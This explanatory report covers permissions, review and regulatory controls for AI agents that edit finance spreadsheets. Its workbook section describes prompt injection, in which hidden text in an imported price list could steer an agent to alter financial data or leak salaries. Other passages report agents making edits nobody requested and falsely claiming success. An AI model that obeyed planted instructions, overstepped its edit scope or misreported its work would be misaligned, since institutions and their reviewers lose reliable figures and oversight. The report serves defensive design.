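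Google Sheets can restrict a sheet or range to named accounts, and Google's servers then reject edits from other accounts, including edits sent by a program. The department could give the agent its own account and leave that account off the list for column F. This wouldn't work with delegated access, because Okafor's agent could edit any range that she can. Another setting only warns people before they edit, and a program could bypass it. Restricting edits doesn't keep data secret, since anyone who can view the file can normally copy it.

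Excel for Windows can also open locked ranges to particular users, but this feature depends on worksheet protection and has the same weaknesses. A department that uses Excel should keep its approved results in a separate workbook, where file permissions apply.

Limits on the type of action are the least developed. For example, Excel's worksheet protection can allow sorting while blocking inserted rows, but an unlocked cell accepts both numbers and formulas. Excel's data validation can reject a typed value outside a set range, but it doesn't reliably catch values that a user pastes or a program writes. Google Workspace administrators can disable certain types of steps in Studio flows. Google's new servers for outside agents require a user to confirm bulk edits, but an accidental edit to one formula might not count as one.

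The department's rule, "write a number to B4 and nothing to F17", is therefore hard to enforce with the products' own settings, especially in Excel. The editing service described earlier can enforce it by checking the cell, the content and both identities before each edit.

### Instructions to the model

Users often try to set limits in the prompt. OpenAI suggests the wording "Update assumptions on the Inputs tab only" for its add-in. This instruction is useful, and a good model will usually follow it, but it doesn't change the add-in's permissions. The add-in can still write to the other tabs if the model misunderstands the request or makes a mistake.

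A permission is enforced when software outside the model blocks a forbidden edit, whatever the model produces. In 2026 Pluto Security found that some stated limits on Claude's Office add-ins were only instructions to the model. Anthropic replied that the text was product guidance, not a security control.

An institution can test the limits it has set for an agent without running a model. It can copy the workbook, sign in with the agent's credentials and send a forbidden edit from a short script. If the edit goes through, the limit is only an instruction to the agent and is not technically enforced.

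### Prompt injection through a workbook

Instructions are an especially weak limit when someone else can add to them. The user's request and the workbook's contents both reach the model as text, so the model has to distinguish instructions from data, and it can get this wrong. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in a file that the agent will read, perhaps in a comment or a cell that nobody looks at.

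If a supplier sends the department a price list and Okafor asks the agent to copy the new prices into the budget, the list could contain hidden instructions to make other changes. The agent might follow them as though Okafor had written them. Anthropic warned users of its Excel add-in about this risk during the beta, after its tests found unusual cases where an attacker could make the add-in alter critical data such as financial records. It advised against using the add-in with spreadsheets from untrusted sources. At the time, the add-in ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a much older model, so the warning doesn't show how often an attack would succeed now.

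That advice is hard to follow in a finance department, where much of the work is importing other people's files. Vendors also try to detect attacks, as Google's Model Armor does by screening requests for prompt injection. But a filter can miss an attack, and a better model can still make mistakes.

Narrow write access limits the damage from an attack even if the model doesn't detect it. The hidden text could lead an agent with Okafor's permissions to change any of her 30 workbooks, but an agent that can write only to the visits and cost columns can't change the formulas, the approved results or the log.

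The attacker could still do harm inside the permitted cells. If the agent raised clinic C-113's cost per visit from $45 to $54, the clinic's budget would rise from $928,800 to $1,114,560. The editing service could prevent this by requiring a person's approval for any change of more than 10%. It would need to compare each new value with the value at the start of the task, because two successive increases of 10% raise a value by 21%.

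An agent with limited write access can still leak data. If it can read salaries and search the web, it could include the salaries in a search query. The department should therefore also limit which sheets the agent can read and which outside services it can reach.

### A permission table for the clinic budget

The table shows one way to divide access to the clinic budget if the department stores the approved results and the log outside the working file and sends the agent's edits through an editing service.

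| Part of the budget | Agent | Analyst (Okafor) | Approver (Meyer) | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: visits and costs, Clinics!D5:E44 | Write numbers, within limits | Write | Read | No access |
| Assumptions, including B4 | Write only to cells named in the task | Write | Read | No access |
| Formulas: column F and totals | Read; suggest changes on a copy | Write | Read | No access |
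| Approved results | Read | Read | Release a new version | Restore a version, with Meyer's consent |
| Log | No access; the service writes entries | Read entries for own tasks | Read | Manage storage, but not alter entries |

With these permissions, the service would have accepted the agent's change to B4 on 16 November, refused its change to F17, and logged both. F17 would have kept its formula and recalculated when inflation next changed.

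The limits also block some useful edits. An agent that can't write formulas can't repair a broken one, so Okafor would have to copy in its suggested fix herself. For a larger job, such as adding a column for a new grant, the department could give the agent wider access to a copy of the workbook for an afternoon and then remove it. Google plans to add time-limited approvals for outside agents, which could make this easier in Sheets.

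The administrator column needs the most care because an administrator can usually change permissions, including their own. "No access" in the table therefore means only that the administrator has no access by default. The log should record every permission change, and someone outside the administrator's team should receive notice of each one.

### Two Sigma's model parameters

The investment firm Two Sigma left a gap of this kind open for years, which proved expensive, though the case involved people rather than AI. Two Sigma chooses investments for its clients using computer models that depend on parameters, stored numbers that play much the same role as the inflation rate in B4.

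According to an SEC order of January 2025, modellers at an investment firm had unrestricted read and write access to a database of model parameters. Employees had recognised weaknesses in this by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeller made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

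Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The penalties also covered a separate breach of a whistleblower protection rule, so they weren't all for the open database.

In September 2025 the SEC charged the former modeller with fraud. Its complaint, summarised in FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma* (2025), alleges that he secretly manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to increase his pay. If those dates are right, the changes began more than two and a half years after employees noticed the weaknesses, and restricting write access in 2019 might have prevented all of them.

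A spreadsheet agent has no financial motive to change parameters, but it can change them far faster than a person and may do so by accident. With delegated access to a database like Two Sigma's, it could alter every model its user can reach.

### Who may change the agent's settings

An agent's settings are also parameters, including its standing instructions, the model it uses, the data sources it can reach and whether it must ask before editing. For example, ChatGPT's spreadsheet add-ins support skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for particular kinds of work. Someone who rewrites the skill for a monthly budget update can affect every later update without opening a workbook.

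Separation of duties should therefore cover the settings as well as the edits. An accounting partner quoted in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* recommends separating the employees who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. For the clinic budget, this could mean the following:

- Okafor requests edits but can't widen the agent's permissions.
- Meyer approves the budget but can't change the agent's instructions.
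- The administrator changes settings, after the workbook's owner has agreed in writing, but can't approve the budget.
- The agent can't change its own settings or approve anything.

The last rule needs technical support. If Meyer uses an agent with delegated access, the agent may be able to sign off a budget in her name. If the agent's token names both parties, the approval system can refuse any token with an `act` field, so that it accepts an approval only when Meyer signs in herself. With Microsoft's tokens, it could refuse those that mark the actor as an agent. Neither check works if the agent impersonates her, since its token would look the same as hers.

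Microsoft designed agent identities partly to keep agents out of the most powerful security roles, but an agent that borrows an administrator's permissions might still reach the settings those roles control. Administrators should therefore use an ordinary account when they work with an agent.

The department should log each change to the agent's settings as it logs changes to formulas, recording the old and new text, the time, and who requested and approved it. Otherwise an auditor might see that the agent began overwriting formulas in November but not that someone had edited its instructions the day before.

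Small teams will struggle to find enough people. The chief financial officer of Garner Health, which has nearly 750 employees, told The Daily Upside that the company has four people in accounting and three in financial planning, and that it uses Claude for work ranging from bank reconciliations to the monthly close. A team of that size might ask someone in IT to control the settings, or have an outside accountant review changes to them once a month.

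Another finance chief in the same article points out that several agents don't necessarily provide independent oversight if they share the same permissions or vulnerabilities. If one of the roles goes to a second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same price list, the hidden text that misled the first agent may mislead the second too.

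## How people review and approve changes

Permissions can block an agent from editing cell F17, but they can't ensure that it enters the right inflation rate in B4. If the agent types 2.3% instead of 3.2%, the editing service will accept the edit because the agent is allowed to write numbers to that cell, so a person still has to compare the edit with the request.

### Four chances to stop a bad edit

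A person can approve the agent's plan, approve each edit as the agent makes it, review a separate copy before merging it into the real workbook, or check the workbook afterwards.

A plan for Okafor's request might have read "Change inflation to 3.2% and check the totals". She would have approved it, and the agent could still have overwritten F17. Plans are more useful for settling choices that the request left open, such as how the council's budget should treat a pay rise that starts in September. However, Sabouri and colleagues cite earlier research in which plausible but flawed plans easily misled users.

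Requiring approval for each edit could have prevented the loss of the formula in F17, if the approval screen showed formulas. A screen that showed only results would have hidden the loss, just as a log of values would. The spreadsheet agent ShortcutXL requires approval before every edit by default and displays each cell's values before and after the change, with buttons to accept, reject or accept all.

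The agent can work on a separate copy of version 41 while the department keeps using the original, so nobody relies on an unreviewed figure. When the agent finishes, software lists the direct changes, and Meyer can review them alongside the new grand total.

A colleague may have edited the original after the copy was made, so the software should merge the accepted changes cell by cell and stop if a cell it is about to overwrite has changed since then. Some edits also depend on each other. If the council's agent adds a column of months and rewrites the salary formulas to use it, rejecting only the column would break all of those formulas, so the reviewer has to accept or reject the edits together.

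Reviewing AI edits after they are made interrupts the work least, but someone may copy an incorrect budget into a report before the review. It suits edits that are easy to reverse and that nobody will use before they are checked.

Whichever method the department chooses, each approval should specify a workbook version and expire if anyone edits the workbook again. Because of the separation of duties, Okafor's acceptance of an edit can't replace Meyer's review.

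### The settings in Copilot and Claude

Copilot in Excel has a "Chat only" mode, an "Allow editing" mode, which is the default for many users, and a plan mode, which lists the steps and lets the user adjust them before Copilot changes anything. While editing, Copilot highlights the changed cells and marks the changed sheets with a green tab. Microsoft says these marks clear at the end of the turn, so Okafor might notice a highlight on F17, but Meyer wouldn't see one when she opened the file at 11:05.

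Anthropic's add-in has three permission modes. The table shows where each product's settings let a user stop a bad edit.

| Setting | What happens | Main chance to stop a bad edit |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, "Chat only" | Copilot suggests changes and the user makes them | Before any edit |
| Copilot, plan mode | Copilot shows its steps first | The plan |
| Copilot, "Allow editing" | Copilot edits and highlights the cells | Afterwards |
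| Claude, "Ask before edits" | Claude pauses when it needs to change the workbook | Each edit or script |
| Claude, "Accept all edits" | Most edits go ahead without a prompt | Afterwards |
| Claude, "Skip all permissions" | Claude drops most of the remaining prompts too | Afterwards |

Even in the last mode, the add-in prompts the user before a script takes a step that it treats as a security risk. Anthropic says Claude also warns users before overwriting existing data and asks them to confirm risky operations. A department should test whether replacing a formula with a number triggers any of these prompts in the mode it uses.

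Neither product's settings provide a full staged review, but users can do one by hand. Anthropic advises them to work from a trusted copy when asking for wide edits, and to review all changes before finalising their work. It doesn't recommend the add-in for audit-critical calculations unless someone verifies them.

### How often agents make mistakes

How much review an institution needs depends partly on how reliable its agents are. The Decoder's *Microsoft adds autonomous AI agents to Copilot for Office apps* reported that Microsoft's agent mode, when introduced, scored 57.2% on SpreadsheetBench, a set of test tasks from Excel forums, compared with 71.3% for people. Older scores like this one are a poor guide because models have since improved and researchers have moved on to harder tests.

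*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) comes closest to institutional work. Its 321 tasks use business workbooks, and each requires changes to 594 cells on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 77.2% of the target cells right but completed only 34.9% of the tasks. Most tasks fail if any cell in the workbook is wrong, including one the agent should have left alone. On tasks that required finding and repairing errors, the model fixed about half the target cells and completed 12% of the tasks. It failed mainly because it inspected the workbook too little and chose the wrong cells to change.

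That model dates from early 2026, but newer ones still struggle with demanding work. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building 101 financial workbooks from scratch. The top agent passed 16% under a standard that required both correct answers and good workmanship. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, agents gave fully correct answers less than 60% of the time. One common cause of errors was misreading the instructions. For example, one agent paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month.

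*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested whether models could answer professionals' questions about existing workbooks. The best model in September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median score was 19.3%. The test did not involve editing, but an agent that misreads a workbook is likely to edit it badly.

Garre and colleagues built their test from work that AI models had already failed at, so these figures don't mean that agents get most budget edits wrong. A request to change one inflation rate is far easier than any task in the test. But after a job with hundreds of edits, a reviewer should expect to find an error.

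Some of those faults will be changes that nobody requested, which *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) calls over-editing. In its example, an analyst asks an agent to correct California's January electricity total in a workbook and a set of slides. An agent that fixes only the workbook has under-edited, and one that fixes both but also rewrites the raw records has over-edited. *DUET* (2026) counts collateral changes as defects even if the requested change is right, which would make a good acceptance standard. It also forbids replacing live formulas with their current values when restructuring data, a fault much like the one in F17.

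Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage builds up over a series of edits. They gave models pairs of opposite tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger by expense category and then merging it again, so a perfect model would end up with the original document. After 20 edits, three leading models had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. That works out to about 1.4% per edit, which a reviewer could easily overlook.

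Giving four of the models basic tools for reading, writing and running code made the results slightly worse. However, these models are from the spring of 2026, and the files were plain text. In most tests, the model wrote out the whole document again, whereas a spreadsheet agent can change one cell and leave the rest untouched. The 25% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to Excel workbooks, for which good measurements of unrequested changes are scarce.

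Reviewers can't rely on an agent's own report to tell whether the job went well. In *Back to the Future* (2026), a test of spreadsheet creation, models often reported that they had finished when the workbook failed the strict check. The rate of false success reached 80.7% for Claude models and 43.2% for GPT models.

### The PISTA study

Sabouri and colleagues think people oversee an agent best by taking part while it works. In their first trial, the eight-person one described earlier, participants liked following the agent step by step, but five hesitated to correct it because they couldn't predict how a correction would affect later steps. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what they should question.

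The researchers then built PISTA, an Excel add-in that explains each step and can show the formula, the data it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask questions or correct a single step. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two before choosing one.

Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 took part in the comparison. Twelve were graduate students and the rest worked in financial analytics. Each person did one task with PISTA and another with a baseline, the same agent without PISTA's features. The baseline edited the sheet directly and then summarised its work. One task was to price orders with a lookup formula, summarise the costs and colour-code the results. The other was to weight revenue by probabilities from another sheet, total it by priority and remove duplicates. Each task had five scored parts.

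| Average result | PISTA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction (PISTA's single-step corrections; baseline's prompts) | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Completion differed by only about a seventh of one part in a five-part task. Across all sessions, participants found roughly 34 issues with PISTA and 28 without it, including issues the tool pointed out. The paper doesn't report this difference as statistically significant. It also doesn't give the number of issues people missed, so the higher count with PISTA could partly reflect more mistakes to find.

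The richer explanations are better evidence, since a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Some of the difference may come from participants repeating what PISTA had just told them. Still, a budget officer who can explain how a figure came about is better prepared when an auditor asks.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to participate during the work to oversee it meaningfully, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Their experiment can't establish this, because the baseline gave people only a summary to review. A clear list of changed formulas might have helped as much as participating did. Only six participants used the feature that shows formulas, and one said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel less necessary. The study tested short tasks with sixteen mostly young, frequent AI users, so it is a reason to try step-by-step review on difficult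 jobs, but not to require it for every edit.

The paper's "semantic diff" is useful at any stage of review. Like a compact change record, it shows a copied formula and its range once instead of highlighting every cell.

### Approval fatigue

Better information doesn't necessarily change what reviewers do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that breaks an AI answer about scientific papers into separate claims and shows which ones the papers support. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text, once with this tool and once with ordinary source citations. They trusted the AI less with the tool, but changed the text no more than they did with citations. Time pressure and the effort of reading the extra detail seem to explain why. A finance manager at month-end works under similar pressure, so a more detailed approval screen may make her uneasy about an edit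 without leading her to check it.

Frequent requests make the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. The best figures come from Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people aren't reading them.

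In a more telling experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative. Even allowing for that, a safeguard that fails about 95% of the time late in a session is very weak.

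Some people stop reviewing requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent even more freedom.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with a stream of small ones, though they may just have more opinions about plans.

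Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a separate classifier to check each action. In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, without saying whether this included the Excel add-in. The classifier targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Replacing one formula with its current value fits none of these categories, so spreadsheets would need separate checks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live computer systems themselves.

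### Checking every edit or only the exceptions

Finance teams disagree about how much of AI's work to check. In The Daily Upside's *Can AI Keep Its Time-Saving Promise to CFOs?*, Alyona Mysko, who runs Fuelfinance, calls it a "trap" to go from doing every line to checking every line. She recommends audit logs and clear rules about which exceptions need a person, so that someone who used to check 3,000 rows now checks ten. Aaron Levine, finance chief at the software company Prophix, says people approve every action his team's forecasting agents take, which keeps the process auditable.

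The case for checking everything is that rules catch only the mistakes somebody anticipated. If an agent fails in a new way, a person following its work might notice. Errors are also easier to fix before later edits build on them, which was part of the reasoning behind PISTA. An institution that has to answer for every figure may also be uncomfortable admitting that nobody looked at most of them.

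The argument for reviewing only exceptions is that reviewers lose focus. At 30 seconds per edit, checking 400 edits takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the tests of Claude Code suggest that reviewers would check the last 50 much less carefully than the first 50. Reviewing 40 well-chosen edits takes 20 minutes, and software can apply simple rules consistently to all 400.

On balance, the evidence favours reviewing only the exceptions in routine work and requiring individual approval for the few cells where a mistake would be expensive, such as B4. The evidence is indirect, since PISTA compared step-by-step review only with a summary, and Anthropic tested commands rather than spreadsheet edits. Levine's practice may also be closer to Mysko's than it sounds, since his team reviews automated bank reconciliations in minutes, presumably without rereading every row.

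### What a random sample finds

An obvious way to save time is to check a random sample. Suppose an agent makes N edits, k of them are bad, and a reviewer checks n. The chance of finding at least one bad edit is:

`1 - C(N-k, n) / C(N, n)`

C(N, n) is the number of samples of n edits that the reviewer could draw from N. C(N-k, n) is the number of those samples that contain only good edits. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every bad edit.

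For 400 edits with four bad ones and a sample of 40, most of the terms cancel:

`1 - (360 × 359 × 358 × 357) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.345`

The reviewer finds at least one bad edit about 34.5% of the time, so the sample looks clean nearly two times out of three. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewer would have to check 211 of the 400 edits. If only one edit is bad, as in the clinic budget, a reviewer who samples 40 edits finds it 10% of the time.

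Sampling works much better for widespread faults. If a faulty script spoils 40 of the 400 edits, the same sample includes at least one of them 98.8% of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread faults, though it remains poor evidence that every cell is right.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad edit she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the 34.5% falls to 18.6%. It requires a random sample too, so it doesn't apply if she just reads the first 40 rows. If an agent copies one formula into 400 cells, the reviewer should check the formula once and confirm the range instead of sampling the copies.

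### Ranking the edits

A reviewer can do better by looking first at the edits most likely to matter. The simplest guide is the number of results that depend on the edited cell, which the software can count. Another is whether the edit replaced a formula with a typed number. This second test suits spreadsheet agents well because Yen and colleagues found that they tend to enter numbers where formulas belong.

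Suppose the council asks an agent to enter 397 new salaries from a personnel list and set the pay rise to 4%. The agent also overwrites two formulas, which makes 400 direct changes. Four are bad:

| Bad edit | Dependent results | Formula lost? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rise in Inputs!B2 entered as 0.4% | 813 | No |
| Formula in D57 replaced with its current result | 3 | Yes |
| One department total replaced with its current result | 1 | Yes |
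| Salary in C210 entered as 34,200 instead of 32,400 | 4 | No |

The pay rise ranks first because it has the most dependent results, and the formula test flags the two overwritten cells. The reviewer therefore finds three of the four faults in her first three checks. If she spends her remaining 37 checks on a random sample of the 397 salaries, she has a 9.3% chance of finding the fourth. The example favours the method because three of the faults are of the kinds it is designed to detect, but such faults can stay in a workbook for years.

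Software can instead measure each edit's downstream effect in money, by recalculating the grand total with and without it. This helps reviewers find large errors in ordinary inputs. But the two overwritten formulas would score zero, because their cells currently show the right numbers, so reviewers still need the formula test alongside either measure.

Neither measure picks out the wrong salary in C210, which looks like the other 396. The council doesn't need to sample here, because ordinary code can compare every salary in the workbook with the personnel list and report the one that differs. This check takes little effort, but it depends on the list being accurate.

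Ranking can also raise false alarms. Finance staff often replace a forecast formula with the actual figure once a month has closed, and an agent may do the same on request. If the tool flags 60 of these changes every month, people will soon start approving flagged changes without checking them, too. The council could exempt closed months from the formula test, as long as someone other than the agent decides which months are closed.

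Changes to a sheet's structure are harder to rank. Suppose the agent adds a new employee in row 405, but the totals still stop at row 404. No formula has been replaced by a number, and few results depend on the new salary because the totals leave it out. The error itself therefore puts the change near the bottom of the list. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that structural changes may be a common and serious risk, and proposes a spreadsheet system in which users specify how each reference should adapt to them. In Excel, a reviewer should look at every inserted, deleted or moved row separately and check that each total still covers the right range.

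Ranking or sampling an agent's edits cannot reveal an edit it failed to make. Garre and colleagues describe an answer that correctly listed three codes from a clinical data dictionary but omitted five others that the question covered. If an agent left out budget edits in the same way, a reviewer could approve every edit it made and still end up with a wrong total. Before opening the list of changes, the reviewer should work out from the request which cells ought to change, then check the list for any that are missing.

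## What laws and control standards require

Institutions mostly decide for themselves how closely to review an agent's edits. No law or standard covered here specifically addresses AI edits to spreadsheets, and few require a person to approve individual changes. Most of the duties depend on what the workbook's figures record, such as a company's accounts, a broker's trades or the measurements in a drug trial. Two workbooks with identical formulas can therefore fall under very different rules, and those rules usually stay the same when an agent makes the edits.

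### Company accounts

Section 13(b)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires companies that file reports with the SEC to keep books and records that accurately and fairly reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail". They must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that, among other things, transactions follow management's authorisation. That authorisation can be general, so a company could let an AI agent prepare a whole class of journal entries without a person approving each one.

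A company can breach these duties by mistake. In 2013 the SEC found that JPMorgan had breached both duties over the credit portfolio described earlier. An individual, by contrast, breaches section 13(b)(5) only by *knowingly* falsifying records or circumventing controls. If an agent overwrites a formula and the controller signs off the accounts without noticing, the company's books may be wrong even though nobody knowingly falsified them.

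Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, management must also assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and for most larger companies the outside auditor gives an opinion on those controls. Under AS 2201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the auditor starts with the financial statements and works down to the accounts and controls where a serious error could arise. The auditor then tests whether those controls are well designed and work in practice.

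Under AS 2201, a company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a material misstatement, even if every figure is correct. A company that lets AI agents rewrite formulas in its revenue workbook without anyone checking the changes could therefore have a material weakness before any agent makes a mistake.

The standard also treats an automated control as generally less risky than one a person performs, provided the company's general IT controls are effective. That makes sense for a formula, which gives the same result every time, but an agent may act differently on the same request. A company therefore shouldn't expect its auditor to test one month-end run and assume the other eleven worked the same way.

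The PCAOB lists an amended AS 2201 that takes effect on 15 December 2026. The amendments come from a package on how audit firms manage their own quality (Federal Register, 2025), so they are unlikely to change what a finance team must log. A change to AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence, matters more for agents. It sets out how auditors should evaluate outside information that a company provides in electronic form (Federal Register, 2024), and it applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

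If an agent copies a bank statement into a reconciliation, the auditor needs to know whether the company altered the figures before they got there. The auditor can test the data itself or the controls over how the company received and stored it. The PCAOB followed up with a policy statement and worked examples in autumn 2025, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2025).

Management needs a recognised framework to judge its controls against, and most US companies use the one that COSO, a committee of accounting and finance bodies, published in 2013. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework's five components and 17 principles to generative AI. It sorts the uses of AI into eight types and suggests minimum controls. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) lists transaction processing,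 reconciliation and autonomous task execution among the types, and these cover much of what a spreadsheet agent does in a finance department. The guidance is voluntary, but an auditor may well ask why a company ignored it.

### Brokers' records

SEC Rule 17a-4, which covers US securities brokers and dealers, comes closer to specifying an audit trail. A firm must keep its daily record of trades for six years, and its trial balances and internal audit working papers for three. The current text is in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, under *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*.

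A firm that stores these records electronically can either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, when each happened and, "if applicable", who made it. It must also let the firm re-create the original record. Excel's edit history, which users can clear, would not satisfy the rule by itself.

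The SEC added the audit-trail method in 2022, after firms complained that their unalterable copies were expensive snapshots with no business use. Even the SEC's staff rarely asked for those copies unless they suspected someone had altered a record.

The rule requires the individual's identity only "if applicable" because automated systems also make changes. The SEC's first draft required the time of "operator entries" and the identity of the individual behind every change. After one commenter objected that the actor would often be an automated system, the SEC dropped "operator entries" and added "if applicable" to the identity requirement, according to its *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). The document also explains that the rule covers both human-initiated and automated actions.

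### Medicines and trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still uses the phrase "independently record", which the SEC dropped. Its Part 11 regulations cover electronic records that other FDA rules require, for instance in drug manufacturing and clinical trials. Section 11.10(e), reproduced in the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, requires firms to use secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record the date and time of operator entries and of actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes may not obscure earlier information, and firms must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

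The word "independently" rules out a log sheet that the agent writes about its own work. Other paragraphs of section 11.10 require the firm to validate its systems and check that only authorised individuals can alter a record.

Buta, writing for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, complains that many teams think they can satisfy 11.10(e) just by logging who changed what and when. In Buta's reading, the harder requirements are that the audit trail be secure and that changes not obscure earlier information. A log that records the exact time and the new constant but omits the formula it replaced would fail the second requirement.

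In 2003 the FDA said it would interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly and use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement. Firms must still follow the underlying rules for each kind of record, some of which are more specific. For laboratory safety studies, 21 CFR 58.130(e) requires each change to automated data to be recorded with the reason, the date, and the person responsible.

The European Union's counterpart for medicine makers is Annex 11 of its good manufacturing practice guidelines. *Comparison of FDA and EU Regulations for Audit Trails* (McDowall, 2014) found the two regimes similar in most respects, though the European wording is less explicit and leaves more to interpretation. Under the 2011 version of Annex 11, manufacturers should consider an audit trail on the basis of a risk assessment, and should document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data.

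In July 2025 the European Commission published a much longer draft of Annex 11 for consultation, along with a new draft Annex 22 on AI. Draft Annex 22 would bar large language models from critical manufacturing uses, including editing a workbook of batch results, even with a perfect audit trail. A manufacturer should confirm which versions are in force before it lets an agent make such edits.

### Banks and their models

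American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic calculations "such as those found within spreadsheets". The guidance therefore doesn't cover a branch budget in Excel, but it would cover a value-at-risk model like JPMorgan's, even if the bank built it in Excel.

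A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If an agent changes a divisor in a value-at-risk workbook, the guidance still applies to the workbook, which the bank should validate and monitor, but not to the agent. The bank has to choose suitable controls for the agent itself. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

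The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In November the agency published a framework for its examiners that refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the administration's term. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should grow with the consequences of failure. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

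According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a bank may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The constant 928,800 in F17 was the right number that day, but if the clinic budget had belonged to a bank, an examiner could still have counted the edit as a control failure because nobody had asked for it.

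The framework also distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring with the power to step in, and warns that large volumes of approvals can weaken oversight, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026). The same article advises banks to preserve inputs, tool calls, approvals and overrides so they can reconstruct what an agent did. This is good advice, but the framework does not oblige banks to follow it. In October, US regulators were nonetheless asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

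In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes mathematical methods as well as statistical and financial ones. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for rule-based calculations that are not models but have a material effect on decisions. A large pricing spreadsheet that falls outside the American guidance because it only does arithmetic could therefore still need controls in the UK. The PRA also requires each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework.

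### Public bodies

The main duty of US federal agencies is to keep records that show how they reached and carried out their decisions, as regulations under the Federal Records Act require (36 CFR part 1222). A draft can count as a record if staff circulate it for approval or comment and it contains unique information that helps to explain the decision. If a budget analyst sends an AI agent's draft to a manager, and the manager writes in a cell why the inflation rate should be 3.2%, the agency may have to keep that draft as well as the final budget.

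The UK government's Aqua Book focuses instead on the quality of analysis. It calls for quality assurance in proportion to the risk, and its principles for business-critical models include a single senior responsible owner for each model. That owner remains responsible whichever tool the analysts use. But neither text sets out the fields of a change record, and neither binds a local council or an American state's health department. Those bodies have to rely on local law or their own policies.

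### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Its logging duties cover only high-risk systems, and an ordinary spreadsheet agent is not one. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply to a council's agent that adds up department totals, but they probably do if the council sets up the same agent to score households for housing support in a workbook. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as putting applications into a standard layout, but a system on the Act's high-risk list that profiles people is always high-risk. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a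 general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk, as a council could with a page of standing instructions, can take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a user's.

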